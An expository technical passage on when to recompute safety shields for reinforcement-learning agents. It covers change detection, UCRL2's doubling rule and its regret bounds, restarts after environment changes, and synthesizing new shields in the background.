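Pranger and colleagues proposed a change test for their traffic-light shields, but in their experiments they recomputed the shields every 500 steps regardless. In general, they would test whether recent transitions from each state-action pair fit the current model. The traffic model has so many states that there is little data on each pair, so for traffic they suggest monitoring the average number of cars waiting in each lane. The program would calculate these averages from an initial stretch of observations and then run CUSUM on them. After an alarm, it would calculate new averages from the next stretch.

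Watching a few averages solves the problem of sparse data, but it makes the test less specific. Queue lengths depend on the traffic lights as well as the traffic, so a new shield that shortens the queues could set off the alarm even if the traffic hasn't changed. The program would also have no reliable baseline for a while after each alarm.

The trigger would have saved little computing time in these experiments. Synthesis took 0.12 seconds with all four queues capped at eight cars, and the program recomputed only once every 500 seconds of simulated time. With caps of 30, synthesis took 15.5 seconds, so skipping unnecessary recomputations would start to matter.

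Pranger and colleagues planned to explore the method in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020), which checks whether a running system still meets its requirements. The method was designed for interval models without actions, but its intervals work like the LUI intervals described earlier, so its trigger could also be used with a learned shield.

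In most of their tests, Zhao and colleagues started with an interval from 0.2 to 0.4 and gave it the weight of 10 to 300 observations. The interval keeps narrowing while the observed frequency stays inside that range. Once the frequency leaves it, one end of the interval follows the new data quickly and the other lags behind, so the interval widens and the trigger fires. The check takes the same small amount of time at every step, however long the history.

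The program runs a more computationally intensive analysis only then. It samples thousands of possible change points to estimate when the change happened, sets a new starting interval from the data since then, and corrects its estimates from that point on. This took less than a second in the tests. For a shield, the analysis would show which data to discard.

Zhao and colleagues simulated sequences in which they knew the true probability:

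| True probability | Trial of the change | Trigger fired at trial | Estimated trial of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 100 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3, then 0.5 | 500 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 500 | never | none |
| 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.3 | 500 and 900 | 623 and 1,358 | 499 and 896 |
| 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.3 | 500 and 600 | never | none |
| gradual rise from 0.3 to 0.7 | 500 to 900 | 1,003 | 651 |
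| 0.3 throughout | none | never | none |

When the trigger fired after a sudden change, the estimated time of the change was accurate to within about ten trials. The delay before it fired was much longer, because it fires only once the frequency over *all* trials passes 0.4. If the probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, this takes about a third as many new trials as there were old ones: 33 after 100 trials, 167 after 500, and 1,667 after 5,000. CUSUM avoids this growing delay because its score never falls below 0.

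Using only the latest 500 trials also helps. With this window, the trigger detected the small change from 0.3 to 0.4 at trial 924. With a narrower starting interval instead, it detected the start of the brief rise at trial 500 but missed the return to normal. Combining the two made the trigger too sensitive, and it fired four times in the sequence where nothing changed. These false alarms did little harm to the estimates, because the interval still contained the true probability almost all the time. They might do more harm to a robust shield, because a correct but wide interval can still make it block a safe action.

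Zhao and colleagues also simulated an underwater vehicle whose sensor slowed after 300 seconds from six measurements a second to two. The trigger fired at 358 seconds, and the analysis estimated that the change had happened at 299 seconds. Recalculating with the corrected rate showed that the vehicle was no longer taking enough measurements and needed a different sensor configuration. The estimated time of the change also showed which stretch had too few measurements, so the vehicle could survey it again.

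### A missing state or transition

One trigger is the agent reaching a state that isn't in the model or making a transition that the model treats as impossible. A single such event proves the model wrong, so no statistical test is needed, only a lookup in the table of known transitions. Even the widest interval for a known transition doesn't account for an unknown one, so a robust shield may have missed the danger completely.

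The traffic-light program of Pranger and colleagues already records when a queue exceeds its cap, but it enlarges the model only at the next scheduled rebuild. Rebuilding immediately would let the model keep up with faster-growing queues, though it might require a new synthesis for every additional car.

A test that triggers recomputation when a new state or transition appears cannot detect a missing transition before it happens, and the first occurrence may be the accident itself. A transition with a probability of 0.001 takes 1,000 trials on average to appear, and there is still a 1% chance of not having seen it after about 4,600. The test can also trigger too often. At the start of learning, nearly everything is new, so the program would recompute almost constantly. Later, a faulty sensor reading can look like a new state. Waiting for a second or third sighting would filter out many such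 errors, but the shield would remain unreliable in the new state for longer.

### Changes recorded by engineers

Some changes are already known, so they don't have to be inferred from data. An engineer who fits weaker brakes or adds a heavy battery can record the change in a design model. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) link the shield to such models so that a recorded change reaches it automatically.

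Their shield depends on the range of control inputs, the equations of motion and the set of safe states. It counts as consistent only if all three are compatible with every other model of the system. When an engineer changes one of those models and the shield is no longer consistent, a rule replaces the shield's outdated parameters. The program then checks whether the learned controller still performs well enough under the new shield, using measures such as how often it reaches its goal. If it doesn't, the engineer can train it a little further, retrain it from scratch or redesign it.

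Stolz and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles. The shield keeps the vehicle further from each obstacle than its braking distance,

mass × speed² / (2 × braking force)

The controllers were trained with a braking force of 2 and a mass of 1. These values and the acceleration force were then changed while the shield stayed the same. If the braking force falls to 0.5, the true braking distance is four times the distance used in the old shield. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle was heavier, as the formula predicts.

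Updating the shield eliminated the collisions at every setting tested, without retraining. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often because the vehicle needed more room to stop. With strong brakes, it gave the controller more freedom, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Further training helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder but made little difference in most other cases, which Stolz and colleagues attribute partly to the simplicity of the task.

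The experiment shows what a shield gains from knowing about a change, but not how to detect one. The shield got its values only from the simulator, which always had the correct ones. No design model would include brake wear that nobody has measured, so the program would still need to test the data for changes. The repair was also unusually easy, because this shield is a set of formulas and the program only has to insert new numbers. If a new shield takes a long time to synthesize, the agent must either stop or continue under one that is known to be wrong.

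## What does doubling the visit count offer?

The doubling rule ends an epoch when the agent has tried some action in some state as often during that epoch as in all earlier epochs combined. Doubling a count narrows Hoeffding's interval by about 29%, so the rule works like the precision triggers that fire at 10% or 20%, but recomputes less often. It comes from UCRL2, a learning algorithm designed to earn reward without any safety limit. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents the algorithm and shows that waiting this long between policies increases regret by only a constant factor.

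### How UCRL2 chooses a policy

The agent runs without resets and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It knows the S states and the A actions available in each, but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. Regret is how far its total reward falls short of what it would have earned at the highest average reward per step that any policy can reach. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The diameter D is the expected number of steps the fastest route takes between the most difficult pair of states.

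At the start of each epoch, the program builds a confidence set of plausible models from its visit counts. If n is the count for an action before the epoch (or 1 if the agent has never tried it) and t is the current step, the set contains every model in which

- the action's mean reward is within √( 7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2n) ) of the observed average;
- its next-state probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most √( 14 S ln(2At/δ) / n ), adding up the absolute differences.

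The t inside the logarithms widens the intervals to allow for repeated recomputation. The chance that the true model lies outside the set at step t is below δ/(15t⁶), and these chances add up to less than δ over an endless run. The guarantee therefore holds at every step, including steps that a trigger picks based on the data. But the intervals are so wide that, with the reward formula, the action in the running example would need more than 20,000 trials to reach a half-width of 0.05, instead of 1,060. An engineer would use UCRL2's schedule but keep tighter intervals.

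The program then looks for the model in the set, and the policy in that model, with the highest average reward. Suppose an action leads to three states worth 10, 6 and 1, with observed frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the set allows a total difference of 0.2. The program moves 0.1 of probability from the worst state to the best, which raises the action's expected value from 7.0 to 7.9. It repeats this step for all actions, updating the state values each time, until the values settle. A robust shield would instead move 0.1 from the best state to the worst.

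The agent follows the resulting policy until it is about to take an action that it has already taken as many times in this epoch as in all earlier epochs combined. If it had never tried the action before this epoch, one trial is enough to meet this condition. The check takes one comparison per step.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

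34 · D · S · √( A · T · ln(T/δ) )

They also show that for every algorithm there is an environment in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided the environment is large enough and the run long enough. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) raises the constant from 0.015 to as much as 0.0291 under stronger conditions.

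The upper bound describes how regret grows but is a poor guide to its size in practice. With 400 states, four actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, one unit per step, until about 2.4 trillion steps. The doubling rule does not cause the gap between the two bounds. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) keeps the same rule for ending epochs and lowers the upper bound to √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors, by using a tighter confidence set.

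### Why there are few epochs

UCRL2 goes through at most SA · log₂(8T/SA) epochs in T steps, provided T is at least SA. The bound comes from counting how often each state-action pair can end an epoch.

1. Let K(s,a) be the number of epochs that ended because the count of this pair doubled, leaving out its first trial. The first trial brings the count to 1, and each of these epochs doubles it, so N(s,a) ≥ 2^K(s,a). A pair that the agent never tried has N = 0 and K = 0. In both cases, N(s,a) ≥ 2^K(s,a) − 1.
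2. The counts of all the pairs add up to T, so T ≥ Σ (2^K(s,a) − 1).
3. Let m be the number of epochs started by step T. All but the last have ended, and at most SA of them ended with a pair's first trial. The K(s,a) therefore add up to at least m − 1 − SA.
4. For a given total, the sum of the powers of two is smallest when all the K(s,a) are equal. This gives T ≥ SA · (2^((m−1)/SA − 1) − 1).
5. Solving for m gives m ≤ 1 + SA + SA · log₂(1 + T/SA). Since T ≥ SA, the logarithm is at most 1 + log₂(T/SA), and m ≤ SA · (3 + log₂(T/SA)) = SA · log₂(8T/SA).

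With a single pair and 100,000 trials, the bound is 19.6 and the shield is actually recomputed 17 times. Doubling the run length raises the bound by one epoch per pair, whereas a fixed interval would require twice as many recomputations.

### Why waiting costs only a constant factor

An optimistic policy loses reward when it overrates an action, and the possible error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the action's count in the snapshot. If the program recomputed after every trial, the errors over N trials would add up to about

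1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N

Under the doubling rule, n stays fixed during an epoch. Let v_k be the number of new trials in epoch k and N_k the number before it, counted as 1 if there were none. The errors then add up to

Σ v_k / √N_k ≤ (√2 + 1) √N

or about 2.41√N. At worst, waiting makes the sum about 21% larger.

The proof goes epoch by epoch. Suppose the bound holds for the first Z trials, and the next epoch adds z more, with z ≤ Z because of the doubling rule. The new sum is at most (√2 + 1)√Z + z/√Z. Its square is

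(√2 + 1)² Z + 2(√2 + 1) z + z²/Z

Because z ≤ Z, the last term is at most z, so the last two terms together are at most (3 + 2√2) z = (√2 + 1)² z. The whole square is therefore at most (√2 + 1)² (Z + z), which is the bound for Z + z trials. The starting case holds because, while there has been at most one earlier trial, each new trial adds at most 1, and there are at most two such trials.

The sum of √N(s,a) over all state-action pairs is largest when the agent tries each pair equally often, in which case it equals √(SAT). Multiplying this maximum by the width of the confidence set and by D gives the main term of the regret bound.

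By the same calculation, the constant is √r + 1 if an epoch ends when a count has grown by a factor r. Recomputing at 10% growth would lower the constant from 2.41 to 2.05, but each pair could trigger a recomputation about seven times as often. Waiting until a count has quadrupled would raise the constant to 3 and halve the number of triggers.

In UCRL2, recomputing the policy less often saves computing time and also limits the reward lost when the policy changes. Each change can lose up to D in reward, because the agent may have to travel to another part of the environment before it benefits from the new policy. Under the doubling rule, these losses total at most D · SA · log₂(8T/SA). If the policy changed at every step, the same calculation would give D · T, which is too large to give a useful regret bound.

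### Rules that switch even less

Visit counts don't help if the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Programs for such environments describe each state and action by d numerical features and add up the evidence in a d × d matrix. They can recompute the policy when the determinant of this matrix has doubled. If the matrix starts as the identity and each feature vector has length at most 1, the determinant can double at most d · log₂(1 + T/d) times in T steps. With 20 features and a million steps, the limit is 312 doublings, regardless of the number of states. This rule would fit the environments of Hashimoto and colleagues, whose transition probabilities depend linearly on known features.

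Other low-switching methods make epochs grow faster than doubling does. Suppose an action's possible error is 1/√n after n trials and the engineer knows that the run will last a million trials. The program could take its first snapshot at trial 1,000 and each later one at trial √(1,000,000 × m), where m is the trial of the previous snapshot. The later snapshots then fall at trials 31,623, 177,828, 421,697 and 649,382. The program recomputes five times instead of the 20 times that doubling requires. The possible errors add up to at most 1,000 in each of the six epochs and to about 4,150 over the whole run, which is about 1.7 times the 2,414 under the doubling rule. The number of epochs in such a schedule grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the length of the run.

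This trade-off is good for total regret but bad for a shield. The action in the running example becomes admissible at trial 1,060, just after the first snapshot, but would stay blocked until trial 31,623. Each trial of delay loses 15.2 in reward, for a total loss of about 465,000.

The number of switches also has a lower limit. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state tries only one of the A actions there, so an agent needs at least A policies to try them all. This limit does not apply to a shield, which can allow several actions in the same state for the agent to choose from.

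### From an optimistic policy to a robust shield

UCRL2 and a robust shield can use the same confidence set, but their mistakes have different consequences. When UCRL2 overrates an action, the agent takes it, and each trial adds to the count that ends the epoch. When a robust shield blocks a safe action, the agent can try it only by exploring outside the shield, so that count hardly grows. UCRL2's possible error also shrinks gradually with more data, whereas a shield blocks an action completely until its highest plausible risk falls to θ. The summation argument therefore doesn't apply to shields, but a simpler one does.

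In the running example, the program takes snapshots at trials 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At trial 1,024, the half-width is 0.0509 and the highest plausible risk is 0.1009, just above the threshold of 0.10, so the shield blocks the action until the next snapshot, at trial 2,048.

| Rule | Shield allows the action from trial | Lateness, in trials | Lost reward | Shields by trial 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
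| Doubling | 2,048 | 988 | 15,018 | 17 |
| Fixed interval of 5,882 trials | 5,882 | 4,822 | 73,294 | 17 |
| Fixed interval of 1,000 trials | 2,000 | 940 | 14,288 | 100 |
| Interval 20% narrower | 1,654 | 594 | 9,029 | 25 |

Doubling needs a sixth as many recomputations as a fixed interval for about the same lateness, and that lateness is close to the worst case for doubling. Let n* be the trial at which an action becomes admissible. The last snapshot before it contains at most n* − 1 trials, and the next comes by the time that number has doubled, which is no later than trial 2n* − 2. The action is therefore at most n* − 2 trials late, or 1,058 in the example. If n* is equally likely to fall anywhere between two snapshots on a logarithmic scale, the average lateness is about 44% of n*.

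The limit also caps the lost reward. The agent loses 16,112 in reward while it collects the 1,060 trials that any robust shield needs. Doubling can at most double that loss, but a fixed interval can multiply it many times if the agent reaches the threshold early in the run.

The argument still works if other pairs trigger recomputations in between, because each new snapshot contains every trial so far. At any moment, the snapshot behind the shield contains at least half of each pair's trials so far. If the estimates stay the same, its Hoeffding intervals are at most √2 times as wide as current ones. This bound applies to every pair, so it also covers risks several steps ahead, which a test on an action's own interval can miss. In the earlier junction example, the shield needed 118 trials at the junction, and the junction's own count would trigger a recomputation at trial 128.

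The factor of two applies to the number of trials, not to elapsed time. If the agent tries the blocked action on one visit in 80, the delay of 988 trials lasts 79,040 visits. If it never tries the action, the count never doubles.

The rule similarly limits the danger of an optimistic or point-estimate shield. While one shield is in force, the agent can take an action at most as many times as it had tried it before, or once if it had never tried it. For example, the action with a true risk of 0.15 had a 40% chance of passing a point-estimate shield after 20 trials. If it passes, the agent can take it only 20 more times before the next recomputation, with three expected accidents, compared with 27 if the shield were kept until trial 200. An optimistic shield has enough data to block the same action at trial 1,060, after 159 expected accidents, but under the doubling rule it doesn't do so until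 trial 2,048, after 307.

The statistical correction for repeated synthesis adds no delay in this case. The action becomes admissible before the snapshot at trial 2,048 whether the engineer splits the error probability over the 17 syntheses or uses a confidence sequence.

### When doubling is not cheap

The logarithm in the epoch bound hides the factor SA. With 400 states, four actions and a million steps, the bound is

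1,600 × log₂(8,000,000 / 1,600) ≈ 19,700

epochs, or one every 51 steps on average. A fixed interval of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 syntheses. The doubling bound drops below the number of syntheses at that interval only after about 27 million steps.

The actual number of epochs depends on the order in which the agent tries the pairs. If it cycles through all 1,600, their counts double together, and a million steps contain only 11 epochs. If it tries each pair 512 times in a row, it goes through 16,000 epochs in 819,200 steps. Real agents fall between these two cases. An agent that has settled in one region will cause a new burst of recomputations each time it discovers another and learns its way around.

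Many of these recomputations are pointless for a robust shield. Even if every trial of an action has been safe, Hoeffding's half-width with δ = 0.01 stays above 0.10 until trial 265. In the running example, the nine shields computed at trials 1 to 256 therefore could not have allowed the action. The program could wait until a pair has 265 trials before letting it trigger a recomputation, then apply the doubling rule from there. In this example, the shield would then allow the action without delay, at trial 1,060, but only because the true risk happens to be half the threshold.

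Early recomputations can also do harm when the fallback is in force, as they can with short fixed intervals. Suppose a state has two actions, each with its outcomes one step away, and the agent has tried neither. With the intervals that Brorholt and colleagues use, one safe trial lowers an action's highest plausible risk from nearly 1 to about 0.91. The doubling rule recomputes right after that trial, and the new shield allows only the action just tried. A minimum count avoids this but leaves the agent almost unrestricted for longer at the start.

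The program can also ignore pairs that don't matter for safety. If the engineer knows which transitions are possible, a backward search from the unsafe states finds every pair from which the agent could reach an unsafe state within the horizon. The other pairs can't affect any verdict. New data can't either if it concerns pairs whose outcomes the engineer already knows for certain. Suppose 40 of the 400 states remain, with four actions each, and the agent spends 100,000 of its million steps there. The bound then falls from about 19,700 epochs to about 1,970. If each pair must also reach 265 trials before it can trigger a synthesis, these pairs can trigger at most 348 syntheses.

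These savings depend on the environment. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent may be able to reach an unsafe state from almost anywhere, in which case the search removes very little. The minimum count of 265 also assumes that a single action accounts for all the risk. At the earlier junction, which the agent reaches only half the time, 67 trials without an accident would be enough to change a verdict.

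Dropping pairs simply because the agent rarely visits them would be a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) applies a slightly modified UCRL2 to a processor with a queue of jobs, where long queues are rare. It proves a regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of states, because rarely visited states contribute little to the average reward. But in a safety problem, the rare state may be the accident. A full queue that the processor reaches once in a million steps hardly affects its average reward, but a shield meant to prevent overflow depends on the probabilities close to that state.

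### Epochs that grow without limit

The longer the agent runs, the longer an epoch can last. A state-action pair that has been tried a million times needs another million trials to trigger a recomputation, and the policy stays the same until then if no other pair triggers one first. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) shows how this affects algorithms like UCRL2.

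Even late in a run, these algorithms sometimes leave a good policy for a worse one. Learning requires this, because the confidence intervals of neglected actions slowly widen and the agent must occasionally check that these actions are still worse. But under the doubling rule, one check can take as many trials as all the earlier checks combined. Boone and Gaujal call the start of such a check an exploration time. They define the regret of exploration as the expected regret over the T steps after an exploration time, in the worst case among exploration times late in the run.

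Their theorem covers environments where every policy keeps returning to every state and where learning requires checks of this kind for ever. It applies to any algorithm that meets three conditions:

- its average regret per step goes to zero;
- its policies never take an action with a positive but vanishing probability;
- an epoch ends only when some pair has gained a number of new trials that grows without limit as its old count grows.

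The regret of exploration then grows linearly with T, the worst possible rate, because the count of the inferior action rises with each check. For any window of T steps, checks eventually last longer than the window, and the agent loses reward throughout each check. Total regret can still stay low because the checks become rarer as they become longer.

Boone and Gaujal replace doubling with their vanishing multiplicative rule. An epoch that starts at step t ends when some count exceeds (1 + f(t)) times its value at the start of the epoch, where f(t) shrinks towards zero. Doubling corresponds roughly to f(t) = 1 throughout. In several experiments they used f(t) = √(ln t / t), which is about 0.0037 at step one million. In an epoch starting at that step, an action with 100 trials triggers a recomputation after one more trial, and an action with 10,000 trials does so after 38 more.

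When an action has few trials, each new one narrows its interval noticeably, so even one can be enough to lower the optimistic estimate and send the agent back to the better policy. When an action has many trials, a new one hardly narrows the interval, and the ends mostly move up and down by chance. In a simplified calculation with normally distributed rewards, the narrowing outweighs this noise after about 4n/ln t new trials, where n is the number of trials the action already has and t is the current step. At step one million, that is 29 new trials for an action with 100 and about 2,900 for one with 10,000. A bad policy relies on actions with few trials, so frequent recomputation exposes it quickly.

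The guarantees are for a relative of UCRL2 called KLUCRL, which has a tighter confidence set:

- If f(t) shrinks no faster than 1/√t, the worst-case regret grows at the same rate as with doubling, in proportion to DS√(AT log T).
- As long as f(t) stays above zero, the regret in any one environment grows at most in proportion to log T · log log T. The second factor is the price of the new rule.
- If f(t) shrinks faster than 1/log t, the regret of exploration grows only with log T.

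The choice √(ln t / t) satisfies all three conditions. The last two guarantees hold only in the limit of long runs, and only if every transition is possible or the algorithm knows in advance which ones are.

Boone and Gaujal ran UCRL2, KLUCRL and UCRL2B with both the doubling rule and the new rule. In a small environment, the new rule slightly lowered KLUCRL's average regret and made the results of the other two less variable. In an environment with five states and two actions, averaged over 256 runs, it lowered the regret of all three algorithms and shortened the stretches of poor play. They also ran a three-state version of RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent has to swim against a current, for a million steps. They left out the first 100,000 steps and found that the estimated regret of exploration grew linearly under doubling and more slowly under the new rule. Some long stretches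 of poor play remained, which is consistent with the theory because it limits only their average regret. The experiments compared regret, and recomputing a policy takes very little time with so few states.

The extra recomputations matter more for a shield. In the running example, with time counted in trials of the action, the vanishing rule with √(ln(1+t)/t), the variant Boone and Gaujal used with KLUCRL, allows the action by trial 1,145. This is at most 85 trials late, compared with 988 for doubling, but it requires computing about 200 shields by trial 100,000 instead of 17. A fixed interval of 500 trials requires the same number of shields and is 440 trials late. With 1,600 pairs and a million steps, Boone and Gaujal's bound on the number of epochs exceeds three million, which is more than the number of steps, so it doesn't limit the computation.

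A robust shield also has less to gain than UCRL2. If its error probability is fixed and its confidence intervals don't widen over time, it never sends the agent back to check inferior actions, so the theorem doesn't apply. An optimistic shield whose intervals widen over time is closer to the case that Boone and Gaujal study. It could allow a dangerous action again late in the run, and the doubling rule would keep that action allowed until the agent had doubled the number of times it had tried it.

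### Restarts after a change in the environment

Long epochs are most dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose the agent has taken an allowed action 10,000 times when its risk rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The action's count won't trigger a recomputation until the agent has taken it another 10,000 times, with 1,500 expected accidents instead of the 500 expected at the old risk. The change detector described earlier would fire after about 85 trials.

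Even then, old data make up half the snapshot. The estimated risk is 0.10 and its highest plausible value is 0.112, so a robust shield only just blocks the action. If the risk had risen only to 0.12, the highest plausible value would be 0.097, and the shield would keep allowing an action whose risk exceeds the threshold. If another pair triggered the recomputation earlier, old trials would make up an even larger share of the data, so shorter epochs don't help much unless the program also discards old data.

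Jaksch and colleagues handle a changing environment by discarding all of UCRL2's data and restarting it at scheduled steps. If the environment changes ℓ − 1 times in T steps, giving ℓ constant periods, the restarts happen at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Towards the end of the run, they are roughly 3 · (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps apart.

This spacing balances two losses. In a stretch between restarts during which the environment changes, the agent may lose all its reward, and there are at most ℓ such stretches, so longer stretches cost more. In the other stretches, the agent has to learn everything again, so shorter stretches cost more. With the chosen spacing, both losses grow in proportion to ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and the regret is at most

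65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √( A ln(T/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Without changes, running eight times as long multiplies the regret by about 2.8. With restarts, it multiplies it by 4. The engineer also has to know the number of changes in advance, though not when they happen.

With one change in a million steps, the timetable contains 158 restarts. Around step 500,000, the restarts are about 12,000 steps apart, so a change then affects the estimates for at most about 12,000 steps. Each restart removes the old data and also ends the long epochs, because the counts are low again and the doubling rule recomputes frequently.

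The timetable works for UCRL2 because an optimistic algorithm tries actions that lack data, whereas a robust shield blocks them. In the running example, the blocked action needs 84,800 visits to collect its 1,060 trials. By the end of the run, the restarts are about 18,600 steps apart, so the agent can collect at most 233 trials between them, even if it visits that state at every step. The shield would therefore never allow the action, although the action is safe throughout. Immediately after each restart, an optimistic shield would allow this action, but also the one with a risk of 0.15.

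A robust shield needs far fewer restarts than this timetable sets. If the program restarts only when a change detector fires, it can keep its data while the environment stays the same and use the doubling rule to decide when those data justify computing a new shield.

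## Can a new shield be computed while the old one stays in force?

The old shield can stay in force if it is safe enough to keep using in the meantime. The program copies the data and computes the new shield in a separate process while the agent continues under the old one. The alternative is to stop the agent, as Brorholt and colleagues do between episodes. In a simulation, stopping only adds computing time, and it makes runs easier to repeat because the step at which the new shield takes effect doesn't depend on how busy the computer is. But a warehouse robot or a set of traffic lights usually has to keep working while the new shield is computed.

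### The procedure

1. The program takes a snapshot of all the visit counts.
2. A separate process computes a shield from the snapshot, within a time limit.
3. Meanwhile, the agent acts under the old shield, and the program adds new observations to the live counts, leaving the snapshot alone.
4. When the synthesis ends, the program checks the result.
5. At the next safe moment, such as the end of an episode, the program replaces the old shield with the new one in a single operation.

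Copying the counts takes little time. For the Pacman benchmark, they fill about 15 megabytes if every action has four possible outcomes and each count takes eight bytes. But if the program logs a trial during the copy, the snapshot may include the trial without its outcome, and the estimated probabilities then don't add up to 1. The program can avoid this by holding new observations in a separate list until the copy is complete.

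The check should at least confirm that the new table covers every state and allows an action in each. For a shield like the one by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the program can also test whether one more backward step of the calculation would raise the risk bound β anywhere. This test takes one pass through the model, while the synthesis takes many. If the guarantee requires fresh data, as it does for Hashimoto and colleagues, certification should also happen at this point, which adds to the delay.

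The program has to replace the whole table at once because a shield's permissions depend on one another. A shield may let the agent enter a junction only because there is a safe way out. If the program updated one state at a time, the agent could enter under the old table, and the new table might then forbid the exit. Even a complete switch can strand an agent that is already at the junction, so it is better to wait until the episode ends. Waiting also prevents the error in Heck and colleagues' two-room example, where permissions added in the middle of a run allow an unsafe policy. Similarly, if the shield has a violation budget p and a new shield restarts with the full budget in the middle of a run, the agent can use the budget twice in that run.

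### How stale the old shield can become

Suppose the program takes a snapshot every L steps. The agent takes at most d steps during a synthesis, and the finished shield waits at most w more steps for a safe moment. If the shield in force comes from a snapshot at step t, the next snapshot follows at step t + L. The synthesis from it ends by step t + L + d, and the switch happens by step t + L + d + w. Just before the switch, the old shield reaches its

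greatest staleness = L + d + w

If synthesis takes 40 seconds and the agent takes 50 steps a second, d is 2,000 steps. With a snapshot every 5,000 steps and episodes of at most 1,000 steps, staleness can reach 8,000.

Taking snapshots more often reduces staleness only to a limit set by synthesis time. Because each synthesis lasts 2,000 steps, a single process can take a snapshot at most once every 2,000 steps, which gives a greatest staleness of 4,000 + w. Four processes that start 500 steps apart could take one every 500 steps and reduce this to 2,500 + w, with four times as much computation. Even with more processes, each shield's snapshot would still be 2,000 steps old when the shield was ready, unless synthesis became faster.

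In the running example, a delay of 2,000 steps does little harm. If the agent visits the state on every tenth step, it tries the blocked action 2.5 times on average during the delay and loses 38 in reward. The late snapshot under the doubling rule led to a loss of 15,018.

### Requests that arrive during a synthesis

A change trigger or the doubling rule can request a new shield while the process is still computing the previous one. Suppose the program takes a snapshot for every request and puts it in a queue. If a request arrives every 500 steps and each synthesis takes 2,000 steps, the queue keeps growing. By step 100,000, the program has finished 49 shields, and the newest comes from a snapshot taken at step 24,500.

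The program should instead merge all waiting requests into one. When the current synthesis ends, the program takes one snapshot of the newest data and starts the next synthesis from it. That snapshot includes all the data the earlier ones would have contained, so one synthesis satisfies every waiting request, and staleness stays within 4,000 + w. In the earlier example with 1,600 state-action pairs, the doubling rule could trigger about 19,700 syntheses in a million steps, but with merging, a single process runs at most 500.

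The current synthesis should usually continue when a new request arrives. If every request restarted it, requests every 500 steps would keep it from ever finishing. The exception is a request from a change detector, because a shield computed from data that no longer apply may not be worth finishing.

Merging also limits how much the delay can cost an optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2. Take a single action with a possible error of 1/√n after n trials, and let d now count trials of that action. A request waits at most d trials for the current synthesis to end and another d for its own. Under the doubling rule, the snapshot in use at trial n therefore contains at least half the trials that the agent had made by trial n − 2d. The possible error is at most √2/√(n − 2d), or 1 during the first 2d trials, and over N trials the errors add up to at most

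2d + 2√2 · √N

Without the delay, the same calculation gives 2√2 · √N, so background synthesis adds a fixed 2d to the bound and doesn't change how fast it grows. With d = 100 and a million trials, the bound rises from 2,828 to 3,028. In a model with many state-action pairs, each pair can add its own 2d, so the delay may matter for many more trials. The bound covers only lost reward.

### How long synthesis takes

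Pranger and colleagues measured how long their traffic-light shields took to synthesize with the same cap on all four queues. They compared their method with an earlier one that treats the traffic controller as an opponent in a game.

| Cap on each queue | States in the model | Synthesis from an MDP | Game-based synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.063 s | 1.5 s |
| 9 | 20,000 | 0.158 s | 632 s |
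| 10 | 29,282 | 0.224 s | no result within 900 s |
| 20 | 388,962 | 2.997 s | no result within 900 s |
| 30 | 1,847,042 | 15.481 s | no result within 900 s |

With a cap of nine, the MDP method was 4,000 times as fast as the game-based method. The game-based method computes a strategy for the opponent as well as for the shield, alternating between the two. The MDP method describes the controller's behaviour with probabilities, so it computes only one strategy. Pranger and colleagues found that the two kinds of shield performed equally well.

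For the larger models, synthesis time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The slowest MDP synthesis would last only 16 steps at a crossing with one step per second, but 774 steps for an agent that takes 50 steps per second. Pranger and colleagues put each new shield in force immediately and don't specify whether the simulated traffic kept moving during the synthesis. Their shields minimize an average penalty. A robust shield for a model of the same size could take longer to compute because the synthesis also has to find the worst probabilities at each backward step.

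Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without a model in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their program learns an automaton from the agent's recorded runs and merges states that behaved alike, so what it learns from one accident can also apply to similar situations. The shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation in the learned automaton, but it allows actions the agent has never tried.

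Waga and colleagues say the program learns the model "in parallel with RL", meaning that it builds the model while the agent is training instead of beforehand. This doesn't imply that the agent keeps moving while the program synthesizes each shield. The program rebuilds the shield continually, but Waga and colleagues don't say exactly when a new shield replaces the old one.

The running times suggest that the agent waited for much of the computation. In a driving simulation with 200,000 training steps, the average total time rose from 14 minutes without a shield to 168 minutes with one. If a separate process had done the extra work while training continued, the total should have risen much less. The extra time averages 46 milliseconds per training step, which is more than the 20 milliseconds available to an agent that takes 50 steps a second.

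The benefit also varied by task, judging by the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, averaged over 30 runs. In the driving task, this number fell only from 6,403 to 5,662. In a taxi task, where the shield added less than five minutes, it fell from 8,723 to 38. The shield allows untried actions, so many of its updates add restrictions. If an update arrives late, the agent can repeat an accident that is already in the data.

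### Computing only the next decision

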